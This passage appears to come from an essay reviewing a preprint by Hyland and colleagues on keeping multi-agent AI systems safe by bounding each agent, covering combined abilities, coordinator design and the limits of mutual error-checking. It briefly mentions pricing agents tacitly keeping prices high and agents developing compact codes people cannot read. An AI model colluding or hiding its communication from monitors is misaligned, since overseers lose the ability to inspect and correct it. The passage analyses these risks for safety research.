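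Abilities can combine in the same way as permissions. Hyland and colleagues illustrate their proposal with a diagram that plots abilities along several axes. On each axis, the team scores at least as high as its best member, and the team counts as safe if no score crosses a danger line. If one agent scores 9 out of 10 for planning and 1 for coding, and another scores the reverse, together they score 9 on both, which neither does alone. If every danger line were above 9, the team would count as safe, even if good planning and good coding together were enough for an attack. Hyland and colleagues acknowledge that several limited abilities may be dangerous in combination, and that real abilities may not combine as the diagram assumes. They call for a theory of how capabilities combine when agents interact, which nobody yet has. Until one exists, a developer has to limit the messages between agents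 as well as the agents themselves, and test the whole group.

According to the preprint, bounded systems should also be easier to inspect, because people can check a narrow agent against a narrow specification and read the messages that agents exchange. This is probably right for individual agents but less clear for groups, since two very simple learners can easily produce chaos. Messages may not reveal everything either, as pricing agents kept prices high without a private channel by watching one another's prices. Hyland and colleagues add that agents with tight limits on communication might develop compact codes that people can't read, so a limit that saves money could make the system harder to monitor.

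Another premise is that several agents can catch one another's mistakes. Condorcet's jury theorem supports this for independent voters who are each right more often than not. If each is right 60% of the time, a majority vote of 11 is right about 75% of the time, and a majority vote of 101 about 98%. But if all 101 always vote alike, the majority is right only 60% of the time. Hyland and colleagues acknowledge that shared training data and common tools could undermine the guarantee. Since 18 of Anthropic's 30 copies chose the same branch name, a developer shouldn't expect copies of one model to provide this protection. Different models would help only if they made different mistakes.

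Someone also has to divide the work and combine the results. If a coordinator can see everything and command everyone, the system again depends on one powerful agent. Hyland and colleagues propose giving coordinators narrow duties, having several coordinators check one another, and leaving critical decisions to humans. Kim and colleagues offer some support for using weak coordinators. For all three companies' models, teams with a weak coordinator and strong workers did better on web research than teams with a strong coordinator and weak workers. But this puts the strong agents among the workers, and a weak coordinator that can command them all is still a single point of failure. In further tests, centralised teams that mixed models scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than teams made up entirely of the strong model.

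Limiting what a coordinator sees also has a drawback. In financial analysis, the coordinator was valuable because it brought all the findings together. If several coordinators each saw only part of the evidence, they would have to exchange summaries, and might miss a connection between two findings because none of them saw both in full.

Whether the loss of capability is worth it depends on the task and on how much harm an unbounded agent could do. Hyland and colleagues give reasons for their judgement but no measurements. The bug search gives some idea of the size of the loss, since agents confined to the core code could not have found about half of the 266 flaws. But an agent that can search anywhere is a poor choice for a system it might damage.

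Shoham and Tennenholtz considered a social law too strict if it left any agent without a legal way to reach its goals. Applying such a test to a bounded agent requires knowing what resources its task will need. Hyland and colleagues list as an open problem how to estimate those resources before solving the task.
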